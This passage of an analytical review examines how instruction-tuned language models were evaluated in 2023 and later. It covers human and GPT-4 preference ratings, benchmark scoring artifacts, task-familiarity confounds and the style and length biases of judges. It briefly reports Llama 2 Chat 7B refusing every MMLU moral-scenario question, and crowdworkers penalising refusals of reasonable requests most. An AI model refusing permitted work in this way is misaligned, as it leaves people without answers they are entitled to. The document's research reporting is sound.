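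| Model | Benchmark mean | AlpacaEval win rate | Acceptable answers | Against Tulu 65B: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 83.6% | 90.1% | 39.2 / 33.1 / 27.7 |
| Tulu 65B | 55.7 | 61.8% | 79.8% | – |
| Human mixture 65B | 55.6 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 20.1 / 29.8 / 50.0 |
| Tulu 7B | 36.2 | 48.6% | 68.7% | 22.8 / 31.9 / 45.2 |

The 18 raters were more demanding than most panels, accepting an answer only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. Two raters judged the same answers for a subset of 119 examples and agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. But they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, because about four in five answers were acceptable.

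The two raters' agreement on preferences was 0.72, by a measure that gives half a point when only one of them called a tie. Random verdicts with the same mix of wins and ties would have scored about 0.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier human evaluations with fewer examples may not be reliable. That is fair, but their own study isn't much more reliable.

The comparison with ChatGPT reports wins and ties separately, which the False Promise paper did not. Raters found Tulu 65B equal to or better than ChatGPT on 61% of prompts, but more than half of those were ties. ChatGPT won clearly on 19.9% of prompts and Tulu 65B on 7.2%.

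The paper's two summaries of this study don't match. The abstract says both model and human preference ratings "fail to reflect differences in model capabilities" that the benchmarks expose. The section on the human results says those results "largely correlate" with AlpacaEval and the benchmarks, citing as evidence that every evaluation method ranks ChatGPT above Tulu 65B and Tulu 65B above Tulu 7B.

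That ordering is real, but the third comparison supports the abstract. Tulu 65B and the human-mixture model have the same base model and nearly the same benchmark mean, 55.7 and 55.6, yet raters preferred Tulu 65B by 50% to 20%. They preferred it to Tulu 7B by a smaller margin, 45% to 23%, even though Tulu 7B's benchmark mean is almost 20 points lower. So a difference in training data that barely changed the benchmark mean mattered at least as much to raters as a difference of nearly 20 points. This time the judges were people who could look things up and had just checked each answer for errors.

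None of this tests the most extreme result in the study, the win rates of 3.2% for FLAN v2 and 4.2% for SuperNI. Those figures come from GPT-4 alone, because people rated no model trained only on templated data. The closest model they rated was the one trained on the human mixture. FLAN v2 and CoT supply 80% of its training examples but only about 40% of its response text, because the OASST1 responses are much longer. Raters found 72.3% of its answers acceptable. Earlier ratings of FLAN-trained GPT-3 suggest they would have been harsher on a model trained only on FLAN v2, possibly much harsher, but the size of the difference is unknown.

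### Acceptable answers and preferred answers

Tulu 7B had a higher win rate than the 65B human-mixture model when GPT-4 judged the answers (48.6% to 43.4%), but people found fewer of Tulu 7B's answers acceptable (68.7% to 72.3%). Wang and colleagues present this as further evidence that pairwise comparison by a model can miss deficiencies in the model being evaluated.

The explanation is plausible because a pairwise comparison records which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. Suppose one model answers every question correctly in one plain sentence, and another writes rich, well-organized answers, a third of which contain a serious mistake. The second model could win most comparisons, and only rating each answer by itself would reveal the failures. Stanford CRFM later built HELM Instruct entirely on absolute ratings of this kind.

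But the evidence is weak. The 3.6-point difference is 12 answers out of 332, about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. (Outsiders could make a more sensitive, prompt-by-prompt comparison, because Ai2's *Open Instruct* (2023) includes the collected annotations and Stanford AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation* catalogues the acceptability judgments.) The two figures also come from different sets of prompts.

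The ranking depended on which question the raters answered, so the paper's description of the disagreement as one between GPT-4 and people is slightly misleading. The raters did not compare these two models directly, but they compared both with Tulu 65B, and Tulu 7B did a little better, winning 22.8% of the time against 20.1%. If that small difference is real, people's preferences agreed with GPT-4's. The raters' acceptability judgments put the four models in the same order as the benchmark mean, while their preferences put them in the same order as AlpacaEval win rate.

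Four models are far too few to establish a general pattern, and their order by benchmark mean depends on a gap of 0.1 between two of them. The two measures also match only in how they order the models, not in the size of the gaps. The human-mixture model scored 19 points higher than Tulu 7B in benchmark mean but less than 4 points higher in acceptable answers. Even careful raters checking for errors saw little of the benchmark difference, presumably because few of the 332 prompts resembled the benchmark questions.

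### Mixing the two kinds of data

If templated data and chat data help with different things, it makes sense to train on both. At 13B, the human+GPT mixture had the highest benchmark mean, 42.9, compared with 40.1 for the human mixture and 39.5 for CoT, the best single dataset. But its win rate was 56.5%, well below the 70.5% for ShareGPT alone.

Most of the benchmark lead that the model trained on the mixture has over the ShareGPT model comes from two tests. It scored 15.1 points higher on TyDi QA and 13.5 points higher on GSM8K, for which the CoT portion of its training data provides direct practice. The two models scored the same on MMLU.

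Adding the three datasets with OpenAI-written answers to the human mixture raised the benchmark mean by almost three points and the win rate by more than 21. Adding the other six datasets to ShareGPT raised the benchmark mean by almost seven points but lowered the win rate by 14 points. So chat data improved both measures when the team added it to mostly templated data, and the trade-off appeared only when the team added other data to pure chat data.

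The effect is surprisingly large given how little of the text comes from FLAN v2 and CoT. They make up about 41% of the examples in the human+GPT mixture but only about 4% of the response tokens, because their answers are short and ShareGPT conversations typically contain several long ones. Perhaps short examples have more influence than their share of the text suggests, because each one also teaches the model when to stop. The experiment can't settle this, since nobody trained a model on the mixture without FLAN v2 and CoT, and the fairly short responses in Dolly and Code-Alpaca could also have contributed.

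Five months later, a new mixture nearly removed the trade-off. Ivison and colleagues halved the FLAN v2 and CoT samples to 50,000 examples each, dropped Dolly, and added several newer datasets, mostly with answers by OpenAI's models. They also allowed much longer training examples, so that long conversations no longer lost their endings. These are their results for the newer base model Llama 2 7B, with the mean over the same five benchmarks:

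| Data used to tune Llama 2 7B | Benchmark mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 32.5 | 72.3% |
| First Tulu mixture | 43.4 | 64.5% |
| Second Tulu mixture | 43.2 | 73.9% |

The model trained on the second mixture matched the first model's benchmark mean and had a slightly higher win rate than the ShareGPT model. Nearly a third of the second mixture's examples still came from FLAN v2 and CoT, so a model could train on a good deal of templated data and still do well in GPT-4's comparisons. Ivison and colleagues attribute the result to the larger share of data with origins similar to ShareGPT's, but they changed too many things at once to be sure.

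They then trained the 7B model further with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. The win rate rose from 73.9% to 85.1%, while the benchmark mean fell from 43.2 to 43.0.

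## What the benchmark scores captured

A model's benchmark score depends on at least three things: the knowledge and skill it gained in pretraining, its familiarity with the type of task, and whether its answer is in the format the scoring program accepts. A few thousand training examples probably can't add much knowledge, but they can easily change how a model answers. When a score changed after instruction tuning, task familiarity or answer format was often part of the reason.

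The Tulu study by Wang and colleagues shows how much the form of an answer can affect scores. On BIG-Bench Hard with worked reasoning in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.0, and LLaMA 65B tuned on the human mixture scored 54.8. When the models had to answer directly, GPT-4 fell to 50.9 and the LLaMA model scored 53.1. The LLaMA model probably wasn't the better reasoner. GPT-4 could no longer work through each problem, and it may also have written an explanation where the scoring required a single word. The LLaMA model had trained on 100,000 FLAN v2 examples, most of which call for bare answers of that kind.

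### How a program marks an answer

On MMLU, the scoring program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Suppose a chat-tuned model gives a 90% probability to "The", as the start of a sentence, 3% to B and 2% to C. The program records B as the answer. Wordiness doesn't lower the model's score, but the score is based on tokens that the model was unlikely to produce.

GSM8K scoring compares only the last number in a model's response with the correct answer. If the correct answer is 24 and the model writes "There are 24 eggs, which is exactly 2 dozen", the scoring program extracts 2 and marks the answer wrong.

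When models reason before answering BIG-Bench Hard questions, the Tulu team's program takes the first word after "So the answer is" as the answer, or the whole response if that phrase is missing. LLaMA 7B tuned on SuperNI scored 3.3 this way but 37.4 when it answered directly, five points above the untuned model, so the questions themselves clearly weren't too hard for it. The 13B version scored only 4.5 with reasoning and 9.4 without, but since the smaller model reached 37.4 with the same training data, the format of the answers is probably to blame there too. Tuning on ShareGPT had the opposite effect, with the 13B model scoring 40.4 with reasoning and 23.1 without, while the untuned model scored about the same both ways.

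TyDi QA uses token F1, which is sensitive to every extra word. Take the question "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", with the reference answer "Marie Curie". A model might reply, "That was Marie Curie, who won in 1903 and then won again eight years later." This is correct and has 15 words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/15 and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × (2/15) × 1 / (2/15 + 1) = 4/17, or about 0.24.

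Under exact match, which is stricter, the same sentence scores zero. Here are the scores for some other replies:

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| It was Marie Curie | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| The 15-word sentence | yes | 0 | 0.24 |
| Pierre Curie | no | 0 | 0.50 |

The wrong answer gets twice as much credit as the correct sentence, because it is short and shares a surname with the right one.

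### Why ShareGPT training lowered the TyDi QA score

The largest benchmark loss among the Tulu team's 65B models was on TyDi QA. Training LLaMA 65B on ShareGPT lowered its TyDi QA score by 25.2 points, from 56.8 to 31.6, but raised its zero-shot MMLU score by 2.6 points, GSM8K by 9.0 and HumanEval by 9.3.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its other languages, because datasets like ShareGPT contain little non-English text. That is possible, but a simpler explanation could be that the scoring rule penalizes extra words. Suppose the reference answers average two words, and the untuned model gave only those words whenever it was right. If the tuned model was right just as often but wrote about five words each time, its score would fall by roughly the amount observed.

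The 13B models allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. All the datasets below except Open Assistant 1 are entirely or mostly in English.

| Data used to tune LLaMA 13B | Average response (tokens) | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.2 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 40.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 41.3 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 31.1 |
| Dolly | 91 | 46.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 23.5 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 33.4 |
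| ShareGPT | 358 | 30.5 |

A lack of other languages does not seem to be the main cause of the lower TyDi QA scores. Among the English datasets, Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct lowered the score by only about two points each, and Dolly raised it. Open Assistant 1, the one multilingual dataset, lowered it by almost ten points, though it may contain little text in the languages that TyDi QA tests.

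The two Alpaca datasets provide the best evidence that longer training responses lower the score. Their requests are identical, but training on GPT-4's longer responses gave a score 7.6 points lower. Length isn't the whole explanation, because the model trained on Dolly did far better than the Alpaca model even though Dolly's responses are longer. Dolly's requests average 118 tokens, compared with 28 for Alpaca, probably because many of them include a passage to work from. If so, training on Dolly gave the model practice at extracting answers from a text, which TyDi QA requires.

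ChatGPT scored 51.9 on TyDi QA, below the 56.8 of untuned LLaMA 65B, although it beat that model by between 8 and 42 points on the four other main benchmarks. Its lower TyDi QA score also seems more likely to come from a habit of answering in sentences than from a specific problem with reading passages in other languages.

Wang and colleagues also ran TyDi QA without the passage. Training on ShareGPT cut the 65B model's score from 18.1 to 9.8 in this setting, close to the proportion it lost with the passage. Longer responses could cause this drop by diluting the same number of correct answers, but forgetting could also cause it. Counting how often the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response would be a simple way to separate the two, but the Tulu paper has no such count and tests neither explanation. The drop probably came mostly from wordiness and partly from forgetting.

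The same problem may affect the Natural Questions scores in the False Promise study. LLaMA 13B lost five points after being trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer written as a full sentence. The three solved examples in the prompt should have reduced the problem, although one example didn't prevent it on TyDi QA. ChatGPT's score of 31 may also be too low for this reason. The study's MMLU scores barely changed, which fits this explanation because MMLU answers are single letters and can't be marked wrong for being too long.

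### Answer letters and written answers

MMLU avoids the problem of length, but the letter a model gives the highest probability isn't always the one it would choose in writing. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two disagree. They told six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They recorded the most probable letter, then let each model write its response and used a trained classifier to identify the option it had chosen.

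| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the smallest Llama model, the two methods gave different answers to more than half of the questions. The usual method, which compares answer letters at the first token, underestimated the model's accuracy by six points. One reason is that chat models often open with a word like "Sure", so the first token carries little information about the answer. Another is that the model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. These refusals lowered its score only when the classifier read its text, though that score was still higher overall.

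A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token choices when the prompts varied. Where the two methods agreed, as with one Mistral model, they were about equally stable.

An error of six or seven points would matter in the 2023 comparisons because it is about the size of FLAN v2's lead over OASST1 on MMLU at 13B. Some of that lead may have come from scoring only the answer letter when the OASST1 model had learned to begin with a sentence. The published scores offer some support for this. When Wang and colleagues added five solved examples to the MMLU prompt, their OASST1 model's score fell from 43.3 to 36.7. The examples can't have removed knowledge from the model, so the prompt format must have caused the drop.

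Comparing the two teams' five-shot scores gives a similar picture:

| LLaMA 13B, five-shot MMLU | QLoRA | Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Tuned on FLAN v2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Tuned on OASST1 | 46.4 | 36.7 |

The teams' scores agree to within half a point for the untuned model and for FLAN v2, but differ by almost ten points for OASST1. The teams selected the conversations and trained the models differently, but I would not expect either difference to remove enough knowledge of law and chemistry to lower the score by ten points.

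But chat training doesn't always have this effect. The Tulu team's ShareGPT model got 49.3 on zero-shot MMLU under the same marking rule, only 1.3 points behind FLAN v2.

### Familiarity with the type of task

Dettmers and colleagues explain FLAN v2's high MMLU scores by saying that the dataset is similar to MMLU and unlike the Vicuna questions. This makes sense, because many of FLAN v2's examples are multiple-choice questions like MMLU's. They also say that Chip2 is similar to the Vicuna questions and unlike MMLU, which is less convincing because the Chip2 model came only fifth of eight in the ratings.

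If FLAN v2 mainly taught LLaMA how to answer such questions, it should have helped least when the model could already do so. In the QLoRA experiments, its gain over the untuned model did shrink as model size grew, from 9.4 points at 7B to 4.5 at 13B, 1.4 at 33B and 0.5 at 65B. Adding solved examples to the prompt had a similar effect in the Tulu scores. FLAN v2's lead over untuned LLaMA 13B was 8.3 points with no solved examples and 4.8 with five, so five examples closed more than 40% of the gap that training on 100,000 examples had opened.

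In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested the role of familiarity more directly. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's format or subject to choose training data. The test questions stay out of the training set, so this isn't cheating, but it can make two models hard to compare. They propose giving every model the same task-related training before testing it.

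They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the score from random guessing. The constant c marks where scores begin to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computation.

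Before the extra fine-tuning, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

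The researchers also recreated the gap deliberately by training copies of the older models, including LLaMA, in the same way. These copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The MMLU gain is close to the one FLAN v2 produced for LLaMA 7B. After both groups were trained further in this way, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Perhaps the clearest result came from changing the test format. In a "cloze" test, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option, written out in full, to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this format, the newer models' advantage on MMLU fell from 6.8 points to 0.8 without any extra training. On ARC, a set of school science questions usually scored by the cloze method, the newer models' advantage rose from 0.1 points to 12 when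 the researchers rewrote the test as multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

This is convincing for MMLU, because the practice questions were largely reading comprehension and can't have taught the models much medicine or law. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems might well teach a model some mathematics. In that case, the gap closed partly because the weaker models caught up in skill. The method also worked less well on harder tests. On the most difficult competition problems in MATH, the newer models' lead shrank only from 1.6 points to 1.3.

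None of these experiments compared FLAN v2 with chat data, but the researchers repeated the main experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models' advantage fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. They suggest the original gap was so large because developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Alpaca aimed for human preference, while later developers also aimed for benchmark scores.

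In a larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks' model rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of pairs before training and 88% after.

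Natural Questions had agreed least with the other benchmarks, but its agreement with them rose from 0.23 before the training to 0.74 afterwards. Its ranking had therefore differed largely because some models were better prepared for the test, which is another reason to doubt that the imitation models' lower scores on it reflected lost knowledge.

Tuning a model on FLAN v2 or ShareGPT is meant to make its abilities available without more training, so giving models equal practice on 50,000 examples could erase the difference that the 2023 studies set out to measure. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still the right way to judge a model that people will use as it is. Their method helps explain where a difference between models came from, but a difference in familiarity can still matter to a user.

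The choice of practice data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Instead of fine-tuning on practice data, they propose using reinforcement learning on the test questions. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each remaining question many times and gets a reward for matching its most common answer, so it never sees the correct answers to those questions.

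Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were on average 27 points higher than the base model's, and the procedure removed almost all of that gap. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning came from greater familiarity instead. That may go too far, because the procedure resembles the training that some of the fine-tuned versions had received and could have improved the base model's reasoning too. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, which suggests that they learned something from copying a stronger model's reasoning that practice alone did not teach.

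### What a score is supposed to measure

In psychology, "construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models in a review of 445 articles from leading conferences. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when the task is only weakly linked to the quality it is meant to test, and it offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

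The Tulu study lists MMLU as its test of factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because multiple choice let them test knowledge without judging open-ended writing. That was reasonable, but the cloze results show that a model could gain several points by learning how to pick a letter, without knowing more facts.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that any test format can reveal what a model knows independently of the task. It followed one model through pretraining and tested the same facts in several forms. The model became competent at completing statements after about 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could judge whether a statement was true only in the last stage of training. Even when the model could already retrieve a fact in another form, it retrieved that fact for an open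 question by the expected point in training only about half the time. Knowing a fact is therefore partly separate from being able to use it in a given task, so a drop on one test doesn't show that the model has lost the fact.

Developers also have reasons to prepare their models for popular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats this as a game between companies and proves that ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome, meaning one where no company could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the organizers give every model the same tuning before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

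### The case for short, checkable answers

A low score caused by the wrong format can still reveal a real fault. If a company uses a model to copy invoice numbers from emails into a database, a friendly sentence containing the right number would please a person but break the software. The TyDi QA prompt included a solved example with a short answer, so a model that replied with a sentence hadn't followed the example. Token F1 is useful for tasks like the invoice one because it penalizes this failure, but that also makes it a poor measure of whether the model understands Finnish.

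Format also can't explain the largest gaps. QLoRA's crowdworkers preferred Guanaco 7B to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT scored more than 33 points higher on MMLU. The largest error that *My Answer is C* found from reading answer letters was 7.4 points. ChatGPT almost certainly knew much more than Guanaco 7B, but the crowdworkers' votes on 80 open-ended questions didn't reflect that difference.

Instruction-tuned models can write fluently and still give wrong answers. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, trained three base models on English and Swedish versions of Alpaca and tested them on 300 examples from SuperNI. Three people rated each answer for naturalness and, separately, for correctness. Every model scored 98 or 99 out of 100 for naturalness, so those ratings barely distinguished the models, but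 correctness scores ranged from 32 to 47.

The same study counted how often automatic scores and the human ratings of correctness agreed on which of two answers was better, or that they were tied. On the English tasks, ROUGE-L, which only measures the words an answer shares with a reference answer, matched the human ratings 75% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 62% of the time without a reference answer and 81% with one. ROUGE-L's advantage over GPT-4 without a reference came from tasks with short answers. On tasks with long answers, ROUGE-L's agreement fell to 48%, slightly below GPT-4's 50% without a reference. One of those tasks was to write a title for a text, and no list of reference answers could include every good title.

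## What the preference ratings captured

Someone who compares two whole answers can consider things that no answer key covers, such as whether the advice suits the person who asked. But a judge can also miss a false statement, or favor an answer because it is long and sounds confident. Researchers have tested what judges reward by altering answers, and found somewhat different weaknesses in human and model judges.

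### Crowdworkers and confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which faults lower the scores people give answers. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Four instruction-tuned models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and false statements.

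The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less. Harmful and ungrammatical answers had no measurable effect, but the models almost never produced any.

These error labels came from crowdworkers too, who may have missed errors themselves. So Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,500 new texts. They gave the models hidden instructions, such as to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to answer with authority, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers checked all the texts for errors, and the authors carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

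| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the authors' count, the assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

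The authors' percentages are rough because each row has only about 60 answers, and the checkers had a hypothesis of their own. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 2% and 25%. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. It is unclear whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because good answers may seem more assertive to readers.

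The result supports part of the False Promise argument, that ChatGPT's authoritative tone helped imitation models' mistakes go unnoticed. Hosking and colleagues showed that tone can hide errors from the kind of rater the Berkeley study used, but they used other models and prompts, so they didn't show that this happened in that study.

Crowdworkers who first checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. The Tulu raters decided whether each answer was acceptable before choosing between two, so they were probably harder to mislead than the Mechanical Turk workers in the QLoRA and False Promise studies.

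### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length against accuracy directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 of the Vicuna questions in twelve ways each, leaving out questions that need expertise or creative writing. Half of the answers had about 100 words and half about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of different severity, and two contained language mistakes like those of a person learning English. They checked every answer by hand and edited those that didn't follow the plan.

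Some of the major errors are hard to miss. An answer about dealing with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. They compared pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji used their choices to calculate Elo ratings for the twelve kinds of answer. Based on the crowdworkers' choices, long answers with several major errors had a rating of 1025 and short correct answers had 970, so the wrong answers would be expected to win about 58% of the time. Based on the experts' choices, the ratings were 892 and 1029, so the wrong answers would be expected to win about 31% of the time.

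Subtracting other ratings from that of the correct 100-word answer shows how many points each fault cost:

| Change to a correct 100-word answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

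The ratings are only comparable within a column, because people called more ties than the models did, which pulls ratings closer together. Crowdworkers penalized halving an answer's length almost twice as much as several major errors, while experts penalized the errors twice as much as the shorter length. GPT-4 penalized bad grammar most, followed by major errors, then short length, then minor errors.

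The figures in the expert column are the least certain because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The experts also agreed with the crowdworkers only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08).

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by only 42 points, while several major errors lowered it by 406. So GPT-4 could often identify the more accurate answer, but its general verdicts depended heavily on something else. Crowdworkers did no better when asked about accuracy alone, rating short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955.

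The crowdworkers mostly seem to have missed the errors. GPT-4 also missed some, but it sometimes chose a long answer despite pointing out its errors.

### What model judges reward

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied a later judge-based test called Arena-Hard-Auto. It has 500 questions, and a model judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The researchers prompted the judge to give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and instructed it not to favor longer answers.

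Across the models tested, and averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. These correlations can't establish that the judges based their overall scores on little except style, even though they suggest it. Each judge gave all its verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised several of them together. Feuer and colleagues analyzed 12,000 judgments from GPT-4o and found that correctness, completeness and style did tend to rise and fall together.

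In their second experiment, they altered all of a well-rated model's answers in the same way and measured how far its score fell with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize major factual errors lightly and unusual style heavily. They are probably right about the direction, but the changes they compared were far from equal in size. In their printed example, the original answer is more than a page of advice on building a chatbot. The "wrong" version reverses a single piece of advice about preparing the data, while the sarcastic version is mocking in almost every line. Many human readers would also mind the sarcasm more. The shortened version doesn't isolate the effect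 of length either, because the instructions for making it also called for removing "helpful tips" and all code comments.

They also found that training on preferences could raise a model's score from an LLM judge while lowering its benchmark scores. They took a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on a chat dataset called Magpie and trained it further with direct preference optimization. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of knowledge and reasoning from SOS-Bench fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The team had assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks as an alternative to LLM judges.

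For eight leading models, the team also correlated the scores from two preference rankings with those from two collections of benchmarks, HELM and LiveBench:

| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (GPT-4) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The abstract's claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong, since these figures are positive. With only eight models, the gap between people and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. If it's real, GPT-4's preferences matched the benchmarks less closely than people's votes did.

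In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well eleven models could stand in for human judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets in which people had already labelled or graded texts. GPT-4o's grades had an average correlation of 0.50 with people's, and its labels had an average kappa of 0.28. But agreement varied widely. Its grades for recipes had a correlation of 0.78 with the human consensus, compared with 0.65 for a typical single rater. On one set of labels for conversations, its kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a single rater.

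One of the datasets, LLMBar, bears directly on style. It tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the user's instructions, and its adversarial part contains bad answers that look good on the surface. These are the kappas with the human labels:

| Judge | Ordinary cases | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
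| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Every judge did worse when a bad answer looked attractive, and the weakest did little better than chance. A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers may still fail when the more polished answer is the worse one, as sometimes happens with imitation models.

All eleven models' grades also matched non-experts' grades better than experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, like the models, may rely more on surface features. The results in *Style Over Substance* don't fully fit this explanation. GPT-4's individual verdicts there agreed about equally poorly with both groups, and like the experts, it penalized major errors more than brevity.

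The judges in JUDGE-BENCH are models from 2024, and stronger ones now exist. But *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested model judges on the same research ideas rewritten in different styles, and found that the writing style still biased their evaluations.

### Correcting win rates for length

By 2024, AlpacaEval had switched to a stronger comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo, which it also used as the judge. AlpacaEval's win rates were easy to manipulate. When researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

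The correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It starts from a logistic regression, which turns a sum of several terms into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = logistic(M + L + D), where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The three terms are:

- M = θₘ − θ_b, the general difference in quality between the two models.
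- L = φ × tanh[(length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s], the effect of length. Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- D = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, the effect of the prompt. Here γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and the ψ terms allow that difficulty to affect each model differently.

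First, a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts. Then a separate regression for each model estimates its θ, φ and ψ from the judge's verdicts. Finally, the program sets L to zero, recalculates the probability of a win on every prompt, and averages the results.

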